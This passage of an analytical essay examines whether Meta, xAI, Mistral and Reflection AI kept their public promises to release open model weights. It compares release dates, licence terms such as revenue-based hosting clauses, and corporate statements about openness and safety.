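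On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a memo on what he called personal superintelligence, which VentureBeat reprinted. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was "now in sight". It would raise new safety concerns, and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The same day, according to Tech Edition (2025), he told investors that Meta had "always open-sourced some of our models and not open-sourced everything". He said some models had become so large that few outsiders could use them, and he was unsure whether sharing those was helpful. He still expected Meta to keep sharing leading open models. Tech Edition suggested that he was also worried about helping competitors.

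Zuckerberg's "always" was only half right. Meta had withheld some models before, such as Voicebox, a speech generator it described in 2023 but didn't release for fear of misuse. From Llama 2 onwards, though, it had published every main language model it finished, and those were the ones developers cared about. So Zuckerberg was presenting a new policy as a longstanding one. His argument about size was also weak, because the largest Llama 3.1, which he had published enthusiastically a year earlier, was already too big for most outsiders' equipment.

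### Muse Spark

Meta did not launch its next major model, Muse Spark, until 8 April 2026. It offered the model on its website and in its app, and gave selected users an API preview. Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that Meta would eventually publish open versions of its new models, but that Wang had indicated some of the largest would stay proprietary. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called Muse Spark Meta's first model without open weights, which is true if one counts only its flagship language models.

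Meta and its leaders expressed varying confidence about releasing open models. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Wang mentioned "plans to open-source future versions" in a statement quoted by crypto.news. Meta expressed only a hope, which the software engineer Osmani, who sympathised with the decision to go closed, understood as a hope to open later versions "if appropriate". Only Zuckerberg's statement amounted to a promise. He gave no date, and Meta kept the promise four months later by releasing a much smaller model.

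Wang gave safety as a reason for staying closed. At a conference on 4 June, he said that Meta has many ways to reduce risks when it launches a model inside a product, and that "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model". According to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026), Muse Spark had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks. The argument is sound but incomplete, and OpenAI had made the same one about gpt-oss. In October, however, Meta published a version of a later model in the same series, after extra safety training. If such training was enough then, Meta could presumably have tried it on the original Muse Spark, whose weights it has not released.

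Money probably mattered as well. Meta expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. PPC Land (2026) reports that its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $784 million in the second quarter from $8.55 billion a year earlier. In July, Meta opened its API to outside developers, and by autumn it was offering its best models to paying subscribers, so the commercial reason Zuckerberg had given in 2024 no longer applied. Meta's business changed while Zuckerberg stayed in charge, whereas Patell and Guest's type shift usually brings to mind a new leader.

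### The August 2026 promise

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published another essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that the main danger of AI was that a few people or institutions would control it, and that the remedy was to distribute it widely. He wrote that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon", but named no model, licence or date. On biological and chemical risks, he wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, but did not say what would count as a harmful example or who would decide.

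Meta was more specific outside the essay. The same day, it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. Meta had distilled it from its larger Muse models, which means training it on their outputs, and Hugging Face (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0. Meta also said it would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. This was the first time since Llama that Meta had committed to releasing a named large model within a rough timeframe.

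When Zuckerberg made the promise, Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's newest model, announced five days earlier, on 5 August (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). But Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, reports him as saying that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models". He therefore knew that Muse Spark 1.2 would probably not be Meta's best model for long, which made the promise a smaller concession than it seemed.

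Zuckerberg also told Heath that he saw the essay partly as a recruiting pitch. Sutskever had said much the same about OpenAI's openness in his 2016 email. Zuckerberg was also addressing Washington. He asked for looser rules on training data, arguing that American open models could not lead without them. He therefore had reasons to talk about openness even if Meta then published very little.

### What Meta delivered in October

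Meta published the weights on 15 October 2026, 66 days after the promise, as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one piece of text, and can take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four download sites and seven companies that host the model.

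Meta also advertised that the model runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At the usual two bytes per weight, the model would need about 1.6 terabytes, so the desktop version must store each weight in little more than one byte, which usually reduces accuracy slightly. Few hobbyists own two such machines, but a small firm could. The model is twice the size of the largest Llama 3.1, so the argument about size that Zuckerberg made to investors in 2025 did not stop Meta from releasing it.

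#### Extra safety training

Meta gave the open version additional safety training. According to the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, this should make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the filters used in Meta's products. Meta still recommends that anyone deploying the model add their own safeguards.

Some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged the model, since Meta had already launched Muse Spark 1.3 by then. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks it much more likely that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with safety training added. If so, it lost only one point on a widely used index of model quality.

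Meta also reported that the model met the release thresholds in its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, its rules for the most severe risks. Meta wrote the rules and ran the evaluation, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In the announcement, Meta did not mention any attempt to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, which was the most informative part of OpenAI's study. It said that a full evaluation report would follow soon. Outsiders therefore had less evidence with which to judge Meta's claim than they had for gpt-oss.

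#### The licence

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but wrote its own licence, the Muse Model License, for the larger model. According to Lambert, any product built on the larger model must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms also cover modified versions and the model's outputs. He thinks this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that developers are allowed to distil smaller models from it. Both may be right if the licence allows distillation but its restrictions also apply to the resulting model.

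The two accounts conflict on the clause that matters most for businesses, which has a $20 million threshold. Lambert says it covers companies that earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business. According to Financial Express, the threshold is $20 million in gross revenue over the previous twelve months, counting affiliates, and the clause applies only to firms that want to sell access to the model through an API or a similar service.

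On Lambert's reading, a supermarket chain with annual sales of $1 billion would need a separate licence from Meta to put the model in its shopping app. On the other reading it would not, because it isn't selling access to the model. Conversely, a small hosting company with revenue of $50 million a year, or about $4 million a month, would need Meta's permission under the yearly threshold but not under the monthly one.

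The yearly threshold for hosting companies is probably correct, because Financial Express gives the more detailed wording and the clause closely resembles one in the licence of Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot above $20 million a year, and companies that build commercial products must display the Kimi name above $20 million a month. If Meta followed the same pattern, a reader could easily confuse the two thresholds. A firm that earns more than $20 million a year should still rely on the licence itself, not press summaries.

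The older Llama licences had a similar clause, but it affected different companies. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, a business needed Meta's permission only if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when that version came out, which excluded just a handful of giant companies. The new clause excludes ordinary hosting firms, which compete with Meta's own API. Some of the seven hosts that Meta named at the launch must earn well over $20 million a year, so they have probably signed agreements with Meta. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations, but a company with investors and lawyers will not want to depend on that.

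#### Was the promise kept?

Meta kept the August promise as worded, though slowly. It took nine and a half weeks, which is about as long as "coming weeks" can reasonably mean. Meta had promised "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2, which allows for the extra safety training, and had said nothing about the licence. Developers who saw Glimmer come out under Apache 2.0 that day might have expected the same licence for the larger model, and for them Meta kept the promise only in part. The release lag was only 71 days.

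On 12 October, three days before it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models yet. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that Meta would offer Wonder first to subscribers of its personal AI agent and Wonder Full to subscribers of its coding tool. Meta did not publish the weights of either model. Lambert ranks Wonder alongside the best American closed models but places Muse Spark Open behind the leading Chinese open ones.

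### The board committee

In the August essay, Zuckerberg also promised that a board committee of independent directors would approve Meta's safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This could improve on the 2024 escape clause, because Meta would have to state its test in advance and somebody other than Zuckerberg would check the result. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* presents the change as taking approval away from him.

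Heath is more cautious. Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes, which let him effectively decide who sits on the board, and so on the committee. Heath calls the committee a meaningful internal check and says the test will be whether it can stop a release when commercial pressure is highest.

Nothing that Meta has announced would let the committee order a release. It can approve criteria and check compliance, but if a model passes every test and Meta prefers to sell it, the directors have no say. The committee could refuse to approve lax criteria, which would hold up every model that depended on them, but it may not be able to block an individual release. Zuckerberg described its role in those as reviewing, and a review may come after the weights are out. Meta also did not mention the board when it reported in October that Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds.

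The committee therefore adds a possible obstacle to releasing open weights and no new assurance that Meta will release them. But if Meta published the criteria and the committee confirmed that a model had met them, Meta could no longer easily cite safety as its reason for withholding the weights. Zuckerberg did not say whether the criteria or the committee's findings would become public.

### Wang's statement and the 2024 essay

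Around the October launch, Wang said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering high-quality open alternatives. TechCentral.ie reported the remark, crediting Bloomberg.

Wang's statement accurately describes Meta in October 2026, and it is more useful to developers than anything Zuckerberg wrote in August because they now know not to wait for Muse Wonder. But it is wrong about Meta's past, since the company had released its most advanced finished language models for two years. Wang's use of "generally" obscures that change, as Zuckerberg's use of "always" did in 2025.

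Wang's statement didn't break any promise in the 2024 essay. But Zuckerberg did argue in 2024 that openness was necessary to stop a few companies from holding too much power, and that argument applies most strongly to the most powerful models. A company that releases only its second-tier models can still believe in open weights for developers' sake, but it can't easily claim to be preventing a concentration of power, because its rivals and users still lack the strongest weights. Wang's statement therefore ends the 2024 policy in practice, and is fairly honest about the change.

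Zuckerberg has a partial answer. In August he wrote that the most dangerous scenario was one in which leading labs trained powerful models and kept them "for themselves". Meta isn't doing that, since its subscribers can use Wonder. But by this standard neither is OpenAI, which sells access to GPT-6.2 Astra. If selling access is enough, Zuckerberg's argument no longer requires openness as he meant it in 2024.

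### Reversal under pressure, or selective openness?

Many commentators read the August release as a reversal. In their account, Meta closed its models to chase OpenAI and Anthropic, then returned to open weights after Chinese companies took over that market. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* says Meta had "read the room" as the price of using AI surged and businesses wanted control over their models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, and The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) framed the launch as a contest with foreign rivals. Zuckerberg's word "resume" also implies that Meta had stopped.

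Pressure from Chinese open models probably didn't decide Meta's policy, although the timing seems to fit. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, two weeks before Meta's announcement. But Zuckerberg had spent the previous month or two writing his essay, according to Heath, so he probably began before Kimi K3 appeared. Axios had reported Meta's plan for open versions in early April. Meta had also faced this pressure since DeepSeek shook the industry in January 2025, and it still launched Muse Spark closed 15 months later.

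The alternative is that Meta has been consistently selective about which models it opens, as Zuckerberg and Wang both maintain. This fits everything since the summer of 2025, but not the years before. Zuckerberg warned of it in his memo, Axios reported it, and the October releases closely matched that report, with a mid-sized model open and the largest ones closed.

| Model | First available | Weights published | Meta's best model when the weights came out? |
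|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 23 July 2024 | Same day | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Same day | Yes |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | No | – |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Same day | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026, as Muse Spark Open | No |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | No | – |

Meta therefore seems to have changed its policy once, in mid-2025, when Llama 4 had failed and Zuckerberg had decided to compete to build the most capable models. It has been fairly consistent since. Chinese competition probably affected how soon Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and how large a model it was willing to give away, but Meta didn't go back to its 2024 policy. If it had been responding mainly to Chinese rivals, it would have been tempted to release the weights of Wonder, which might have beaten their models outright.

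The dates also suggest that Meta releases a large model's weights only once it has a better model to sell. Muse Spark stayed closed while it was Meta's best model, and Meta published version 1.2 three days after a better one went on sale. OpenAI did nearly the same when it released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. One large release is weak evidence for a rule, and Meta may simply have needed the nine weeks for safety training. If the pattern holds, Meta will publish Wonder's weights only after a stronger successor is on sale, if it publishes them at all. Publishing them sooner would be the best evidence yet that Zuckerberg still means what he wrote in 2024.

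## xAI: the promises to release each older Grok model

In February 2025, Elon Musk said that his AI company, xAI, would publish each model's weights once it had a better one to sell. OpenAI and Meta seem to do the same, but they haven't announced it as a rule. xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which runs inside Musk's social network X, and has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. It has followed the rule once, with Grok 2. Grok 3 was due next, and its release is more than nine months overdue.

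| Model | First available | Successor | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Grok-1.5, announced late March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok-1.5 | Spring 2024 | Grok 2, August 2024 | No | – |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 August 2025, as "Grok 2.5" | xAI's own |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | No | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | No | – |

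### Grok-1

On 11 March 2024, eleven days after he sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, Musk wrote that xAI would open Grok within the week, and it did so six days later. Willison noted that the Apache 2.0 licence covered the code and weights, and that the 314-billion-parameter model needed very powerful hardware to run. xAI published the raw model from October 2023, without the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot. Musk had not promised more than that, so he kept his promise.

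TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treats Grok-1 as the first case of xAI following a rule of opening an old model once the new one is stable. But xAI released Grok-1 before it had announced a successor, which is earlier than that rule requires. xAI then kept Grok-1.5 closed, and when Grok 3 came out in February 2025, Futurism pointed out that Grok-1 was still the only open Grok model.

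### Grok 2

At the launch of Grok 3 that month, Musk said that xAI would open-source Grok 2 once Grok 3 was mature and stable, probably within a few months. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* reported that the release was expected shortly. xAI released Grok 2 six months later, when it had already been selling Grok 4 for several weeks, so Grok 3 had presumably been stable for some time.

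On 23 August 2025, Musk announced that "Grok 2.5", xAI's best model of the previous year, was open source. xAI's download page for the weights, *Grok 2*, uses the older name. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* records that xAI published only the finished chatbot model, without the training code, the data or the base model it was built from.

Grok 2's licence was also worse than Grok-1's. Nobody may use Grok 2 to train other large AI models, and anyone who redistributes it must display "Powered by xAI", according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Businesses may use the model if they follow xAI's acceptable use policy, so Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* is too harsh in calling the licence non-commercial.

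The version of the licence that xAI (2025) issued that November describes the permission as "revocable". Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* points out that Apache 2.0 is irrevocable. xAI's permission ends at once if the user breaks a term, and the user must then delete every copy. A company that lost the licence would have to stop using the files. The permission also depends on a policy on xAI's website, which xAI can presumably edit. One clause bans using the model's outputs to train rival models. Another disclaims any restriction on the use of outputs, but a careful business would assume that the ban applies.

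Musk only partly kept his promise to open-source Grok 2, because xAI released it under a more restrictive license than the Apache 2.0 license it had used for Grok-1, the only precedent. The release was also slow, though he had given only a rough date.

### What Grok 2.5 was worth by August 2025

Grok 2 was about a year old when xAI published its weights. Its competitors by then included gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released less than three weeks earlier, and Chinese models such as Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

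GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, gives a rough comparison. By their makers' figures, Grok 2 scored 56%, Kimi K2 about 75%, and gpt-oss-120b about 80%. Random guessing would score 25%. If we assume that all wrong answers came from random guesses, correcting for guessing lowers Grok 2's score to about 41% and gpt-oss-120b's to about 73%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Grok 2 because gpt-oss-120b reasons at length before answering, but Kimi K2 does not and still scored about 19 points higher than Grok 2.

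Grok 2 is also harder to run. It takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs eight high-end graphics processors, whereas gpt-oss-120b needs one. Because Grok 2 was weaker, needed more expensive equipment and had a stricter licence, it was useless for most commercial purposes, although researchers could still study a model that millions of people had used.

Download figures support this. xAI's page for Grok 2.5 showed 9,066 downloads in the month to early September 2026, and none of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered the model. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model had roughly 800 times as many downloads in April 2026. Grok 2.5 could not compete with China's free models, although Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, presented its release as a challenge to their lead.

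Most of the delay was avoidable. If xAI had published Grok 2 on the day Grok 3 launched, the model would have been six months old instead of twelve, and gpt-oss and Kimi K2 would not have been out yet. But DeepSeek's R1 was already out, so even a prompt release under this rule would have produced a second-rate open model.

### Grok 3

In the same post of 23 August 2025, Musk wrote that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months" (Çıtak, 2025, *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face*), which meant late February 2026. On 8 February, a user on X asked about opening Grok 3, and Musk answered "Yes". Only releasing the weights could fulfil the August pledge, but TechBriefly wrote that this confirmation had done so.

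xAI had not released Grok 3 by the end of February. At the end of July, Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, described the model as still closed. In late September, Grok-1 was the only model on the GitHub page of xAI, now called SpaceXAI. This is only weak evidence that Grok 3 was still closed, because xAI released Grok 2 on Hugging Face and not on GitHub. But a release would have made news, and there seems to have been none by early December 2026. Unless xAI has published the weights without anyone noticing, it has not kept its promise.

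SpaceX's takeover of xAI doesn't explain the failure well. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) dates the merger to February. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, had announced the merger six days before his "Yes", so he knew about the new owner when he repeated the promise. Still, the merger and SpaceX's stock market listing in June brought in shareholders who had not heard the promise and may not care about it. Neither Musk nor SpaceX seems to have withdrawn the promise, explained the delay or set a new date, although SpaceXAI joined the open-model alliance that Nvidia formed in July.

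xAI may have held back Grok 3 because it was less obsolete than its number suggests. In November 2025, Musk told investors that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on the same model of about three trillion parameters. Rivals with Grok 3's weights could therefore have trained it further into something like Grok 4, which was xAI's flagship until July 2026. This would also explain why xAI released Grok 2 more readily, since Grok 3 was a much larger model that xAI had trained from scratch. This reason weakened once Grok 4.5 went on sale, but xAI still didn't publish Grok 3.

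Or xAI may have lost interest. The model has three trillion parameters and would need several dozen high-end graphics processors, so few outsiders could run it, and better open models were available by 2026. Publishing the Grok model would have earned xAI little goodwill, and not publishing it has led to little more than complaints on Reddit.

### "When the next model is stable"

xAI has never published a test for stability, so it can call a model unstable for as long as it likes. It also decides when the next model comes out. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but by June it had been delayed several times, as Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reports. If the release of Grok 4's weights had depended on Grok 5, each delay would have postponed it too.

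xAI can also choose which model counts as the next one. It launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026 and Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) calls the August model the flagship, so on an ordinary reading xAI has replaced Grok 4 and should release its weights. But xAI could equally call the newer models versions of Grok 4, in which case it would not have to release those weights until Grok 5.

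The condition protects xAI's sales and, unlike "if safe", has nothing to do with harm. Musk was fairly candid about this, so developers at least knew that they would never get xAI's best model. But the condition doesn't excuse the failure to release Grok 3, because Grok 4 had been on sale for six weeks when Musk set the date and for more than seven months when the date arrived. Outsiders can say that he missed the date only because he gave up the escape clause by naming one.

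### Musk's promises about code

Musk has made similar promises to publish source code. Publishing code is not the same as publishing weights, but these promises are about as easy to check.

Twitter, as X was then called, published part of its recommendation code in March 2023. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026), critics found tangled code full of manual filters. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that on 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the code for the new recommendation algorithm in seven days and to repeat this every four weeks with notes for developers. X published the code on 20 January, three days late. Seven updates should have followed by mid-August, but the only sign of one is an unofficial guide from May, dicemanorama's *For You Algorithm Deep Dive* (2026).

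In July, Musk went much further, promising to make "the entire codebase of X open source, with no exceptions" after a security review (The News International, *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, warned that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Ten days later, Musk set a deadline for the following month and said that outside auditors would check the code (NDTV Profit, *Open-Source Tesla, Starship Flight And More*, 2026).

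On 13 August, X published the code that selects and ranks posts for its main feed, along with some of the systems that filter out rule-breaking posts. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that the published code is 10 to 15 times the size of the earlier public code, and that outside researchers had trained and run the ranking system. The release was substantial, but a social network also needs code for private messages, accounts and much else. In late September, SpaceXAI's GitHub page had no repository for the whole of X, so Musk kept this promise only in part.

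In mid-July 2026, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding tool, could upload the entire folder in which they ran it to xAI's cloud storage. One user reported losing control of passwords, documents and photos this way. Musk promised to delete the data, and within about a day xAI published the tool's code under Apache 2.0, according to *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026).

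Musk had made no earlier promise about Grok Build. Users could now check what the tool did with their files and connect it to a model other than Grok. But xAI disabled outside contributions and bug reports (Vaughan, *Grok Build Goes Open Source*, 2026). The published code may also be out of date. SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor and gave its product the Grok Build name on 30 November, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the command-line tool now runs Cursor's software.

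### Do the announcements follow bad news?

xAI clearly released Grok Build in response to the scandal, since its own announcement presented the release as a step to protect privacy. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*, connects the pledge on X's code to the same episode. Other announcements also followed controversies. xAI published Grok 2.5 about six weeks after Grok produced antisemitic posts, and SQ Magazine's *X open sources feed algorithm* (2026) notes that the January release followed a $140 million EU fine and an outcry over fake images made with Grok. That outcry was still recent when Musk wrote "Yes" about Grok 3.

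On this count, four of six rounds of announcements between March 2024 and July 2026 came within two months of bad news. The exceptions are Grok-1 and the February 2025 promise about Grok 2. But Musk's companies are often in trouble. If there was a 50% chance of recent bad news at any given time, four or more of six announcements would follow bad news by chance about 34% of the time. Six cases can't settle the question, and bad news is easy to find after the fact.

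How far ahead Musk sets the deadline seems a better guide to what he will deliver. He released Grok-1 within a week, as promised, and X's algorithm three days after its one-week deadline. He promised Grok 2 within a few months but released it late and on worse terms. He promised Grok 3 in six months and has not yet released it. This sample is also small, but the pattern is plausible. A company that promises weights within a week has probably already decided to publish them and prepared the files, whereas one that promises them in six months has left the decision for later.

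## Mistral and Reflection AI: companies whose business is open models

OpenAI, Meta and xAI all have something to sell besides open models. Mistral, a French company, and Reflection AI, an American one, raised much of their money on the argument that businesses and governments want models they can run themselves. That may give them more reason to keep their promises, and they have done better than xAI. But Mistral has twice kept its best model closed for about seven months, and Reflection published its first model more than six months after its original target.

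### Mistral's early releases and the Microsoft deal

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. The company posted a download link for its first model, Mistral 7B, that September and one for a stronger model, Mixtral 8x7B, in December, both under the Apache 2.0 license. Developers learned of each model when they could already download it, without an earlier promise from Mistral.

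When Mistral launched Mistral 7B, it said it would release the strongest open models alongside a commercial offering that would include proprietary ones. People who remember Mistral as a purely open company tend to forget the plan for proprietary models. Within three months, Mistral began selling access to Mistral Medium, a closed model that was better than Mixtral.

On 26 February 2024, Mistral launched another closed model, Mistral Large. According to the research digest *Mistral Large*, the company presented it as second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API. The same day, Microsoft announced that it would offer the model to its cloud customers and invest about $16 million in Mistral. The investment was small next to the €385 million Mistral had raised in December, so access to Microsoft's customers probably mattered more.

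Many people felt misled. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act, partly in the name of European open-source developers. Reddit users also reported that the company had removed passages about open models from its website and then restored some of them, though this is weak evidence of a change in policy. Mensch replied on X that Mistral was still committed to leading open-weight models, and asked for patience because it had only 1,500 Nvidia H100 processors. In April Mistral released a larger Mixtral under Apache 2.0 but kept Mistral Large closed.

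### From a research licence to Large 3

In July 2024, Mistral published the weights of Large 2 under a licence that allowed only research and other non-commercial use. Willison notes in *Mistral Large 2* that businesses could use the model commercially through Mistral's paid API. In January 2025, when it released the smaller Mistral Small 3, the company renewed its commitment to Apache 2.0 for general-purpose models and said it would gradually move away from the research licence.

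Mistral launched its next major model, Medium 3, as a closed model in May 2025. *Medium is the new large* (Willison, 2025) reports that customers could install it on their own machines with as few as four graphics processors. In the announcement, Mistral hinted that it would release something "large" in the next few weeks and "open" it. If we treat the hint as a promise, Mistral kept it about half a year late.

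That model was Large 3, released in December 2025. eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* (2025) reports that Mistral released the whole Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0, including this 675-billion-parameter flagship. Developers finally had what Mistral had seemed to offer in 2023, its best model on permissive terms.

Mistral was already using a stricter licence for other models. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) grants the usual MIT permissions but withdraws all of them from any company with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month, so the name is misleading. Mistral later used a modified MIT licence for Medium 3.5 too, according to the model card that ConductAtlas quotes.

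| Model | First available | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Same day | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium | December 2023 | No | – |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | No | – |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Same day | Research and non-commercial use only |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | No | – |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Same day | Apache 2.0 |
| Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | Modified MIT, with a clause on hosting |

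### Large 4: a dated promise without conditions

On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, and wrote, "We will release the weights by the end of the month." Mistral named a model and a deadline and attached no conditions. Security companies and state authorities were still testing the model, and Mistral did not say what it would do if they found something alarming. Either it had already concluded that the model was safe enough to publish, or it did not expect the tests to change its mind.

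Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days before the deadline. The released version had been trained for three weeks longer than the preview, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its score on a test of programming in a terminal had risen from 28% to 41%.

Mistral also acknowledged that the model might make it easier to attack other people's computer systems, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mistral Large 4*. It said it would tighten the safeguards over the coming months. But people who run the weights themselves get the improvements only if they download a new version, and an attacker has no reason to. Mistral's promise to release the weights had no escape clause, so the company would have had to break it to take more time for safety work.

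### The hosting clause

In October Mistral had announced a date but no licence. According to Cornelißen, the terms were more generous than many had feared. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute Large 4, commercially or not, unless they or an affiliate run a business that Mistral calls "Model as a Service". Such a business needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.

The definition covers companies that let outsiders reach the model through an API or a hosted service and give them meaningful control over its inputs, its settings or the training data. It excludes products that build the model into particular functions, and services that only pass requests to a model someone else runs. A law firm can therefore run Large 4 for its own staff, and a software company can sell an accounting program that uses it to read invoices. It is unclear whether the definition covers a general-purpose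 chatbot, whose users can type anything they like, because the licence does not specify how much control is meaningful. Cornelißen advises anyone building such a product to ask Mistral first.

Moonshot and Meta have similar clauses, but theirs apply only above $20 million in revenue. Mistral set no threshold, so even a two-person hosting firm must ask permission. Mistral has also moved the restriction from large customers to competitors, so a supermarket chain with annual sales of $1 billion could put Large 4 in its shopping app without asking. Mistral's 2025 licence would not have allowed this.

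Competitors that run Mistral's open models threaten its main source of income. Mistral charges for running its models through an API, adapts models to customers' own data through its Forge service, and sells to governments and industries that want a European supplier. Of these businesses, only the API is easy for others to copy once the weights are public.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Mistral spends $100 million on training a model and $1 per million tokens on running it. If it charges $2 per million tokens, it recovers the training cost after selling 100 trillion tokens. A rival host has no training cost to recover, so it can charge $1.10. If Mistral matches that price, it has to sell 1,000 trillion tokens. The clause lets Mistral prevent this by refusing the rival a licence or charging for one.

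So Mistral probably doesn't believe that customisation and support alone would pay for its largest models. Its customers also get less independence than the phrase "open weights" suggests. The standard version needs eight high-end graphics processors, so most small organisations will rent the model from a host. They can choose only among hosts that have an agreement with Mistral. Cornelißen points out that the clause also affects European hosting companies, which Mistral might have been expected to favour because it advertises European independence.

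The clause also doesn't protect Mistral from other companies' models. Between the preview and the release, Mistral roughly halved its API price, from $1.36 to $0.70 per million input tokens and from $4.18 to $2.10 per million output tokens. Cheap Chinese models are a more likely cause than unlicensed hosts, which couldn't run the model until its weights were out.

### Reflection AI's funding promise

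Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection AI in 2024 to build AI agents that write software. Openness was not part of the original pitch. The AI newsletter Turing Post (2026) found no mention of it in the investor Lightspeed's March 2025 announcement of Reflection's funding.

Seven months later, on 9 October 2025, Reflection announced that it had raised $2 billion. In *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025), the company wrote that it was building "frontier open intelligence accessible to all" and warned that a few closed laboratories would otherwise control AI. It named no model, date or licence. It said it had found a commercial plan that would let it "continue building and releasing frontier models sustainably", although it had not released any.

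The release date came from press coverage. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* reported that Reflection planned to release a frontier language model in 2026, with open weights but private training data. Founders' Daily Briefing's *Reflection AI raises $2B* gave the target as early 2026. *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026) reports that in a January 2026 interview in Davos, Antonoglou said the release would come "later this year" and hoped the model would be the most powerful open-weight model in the world. In March, Turing Post found no public models on Reflection's Hugging Face page and asked Antonoglou when something would appear, and he replied, "You will need to wait for it."

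Reflection published its first model on 16 October 2026. That was about six and a half months late if "early next year" meant by the end of March, but ten weeks ahead of the deadline if the promise was only for 2026. The early target is the fairer standard because it was the one in effect when investors and recruits were deciding, so Reflection kept its promise, but late.

Lack of computing power probably explains much of the delay. Reflection rents its main training capacity from SpaceX, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that this capacity became available in June 2026. Training the model took about two months. Reflection had therefore announced a target before it had the machines to do most of the training.

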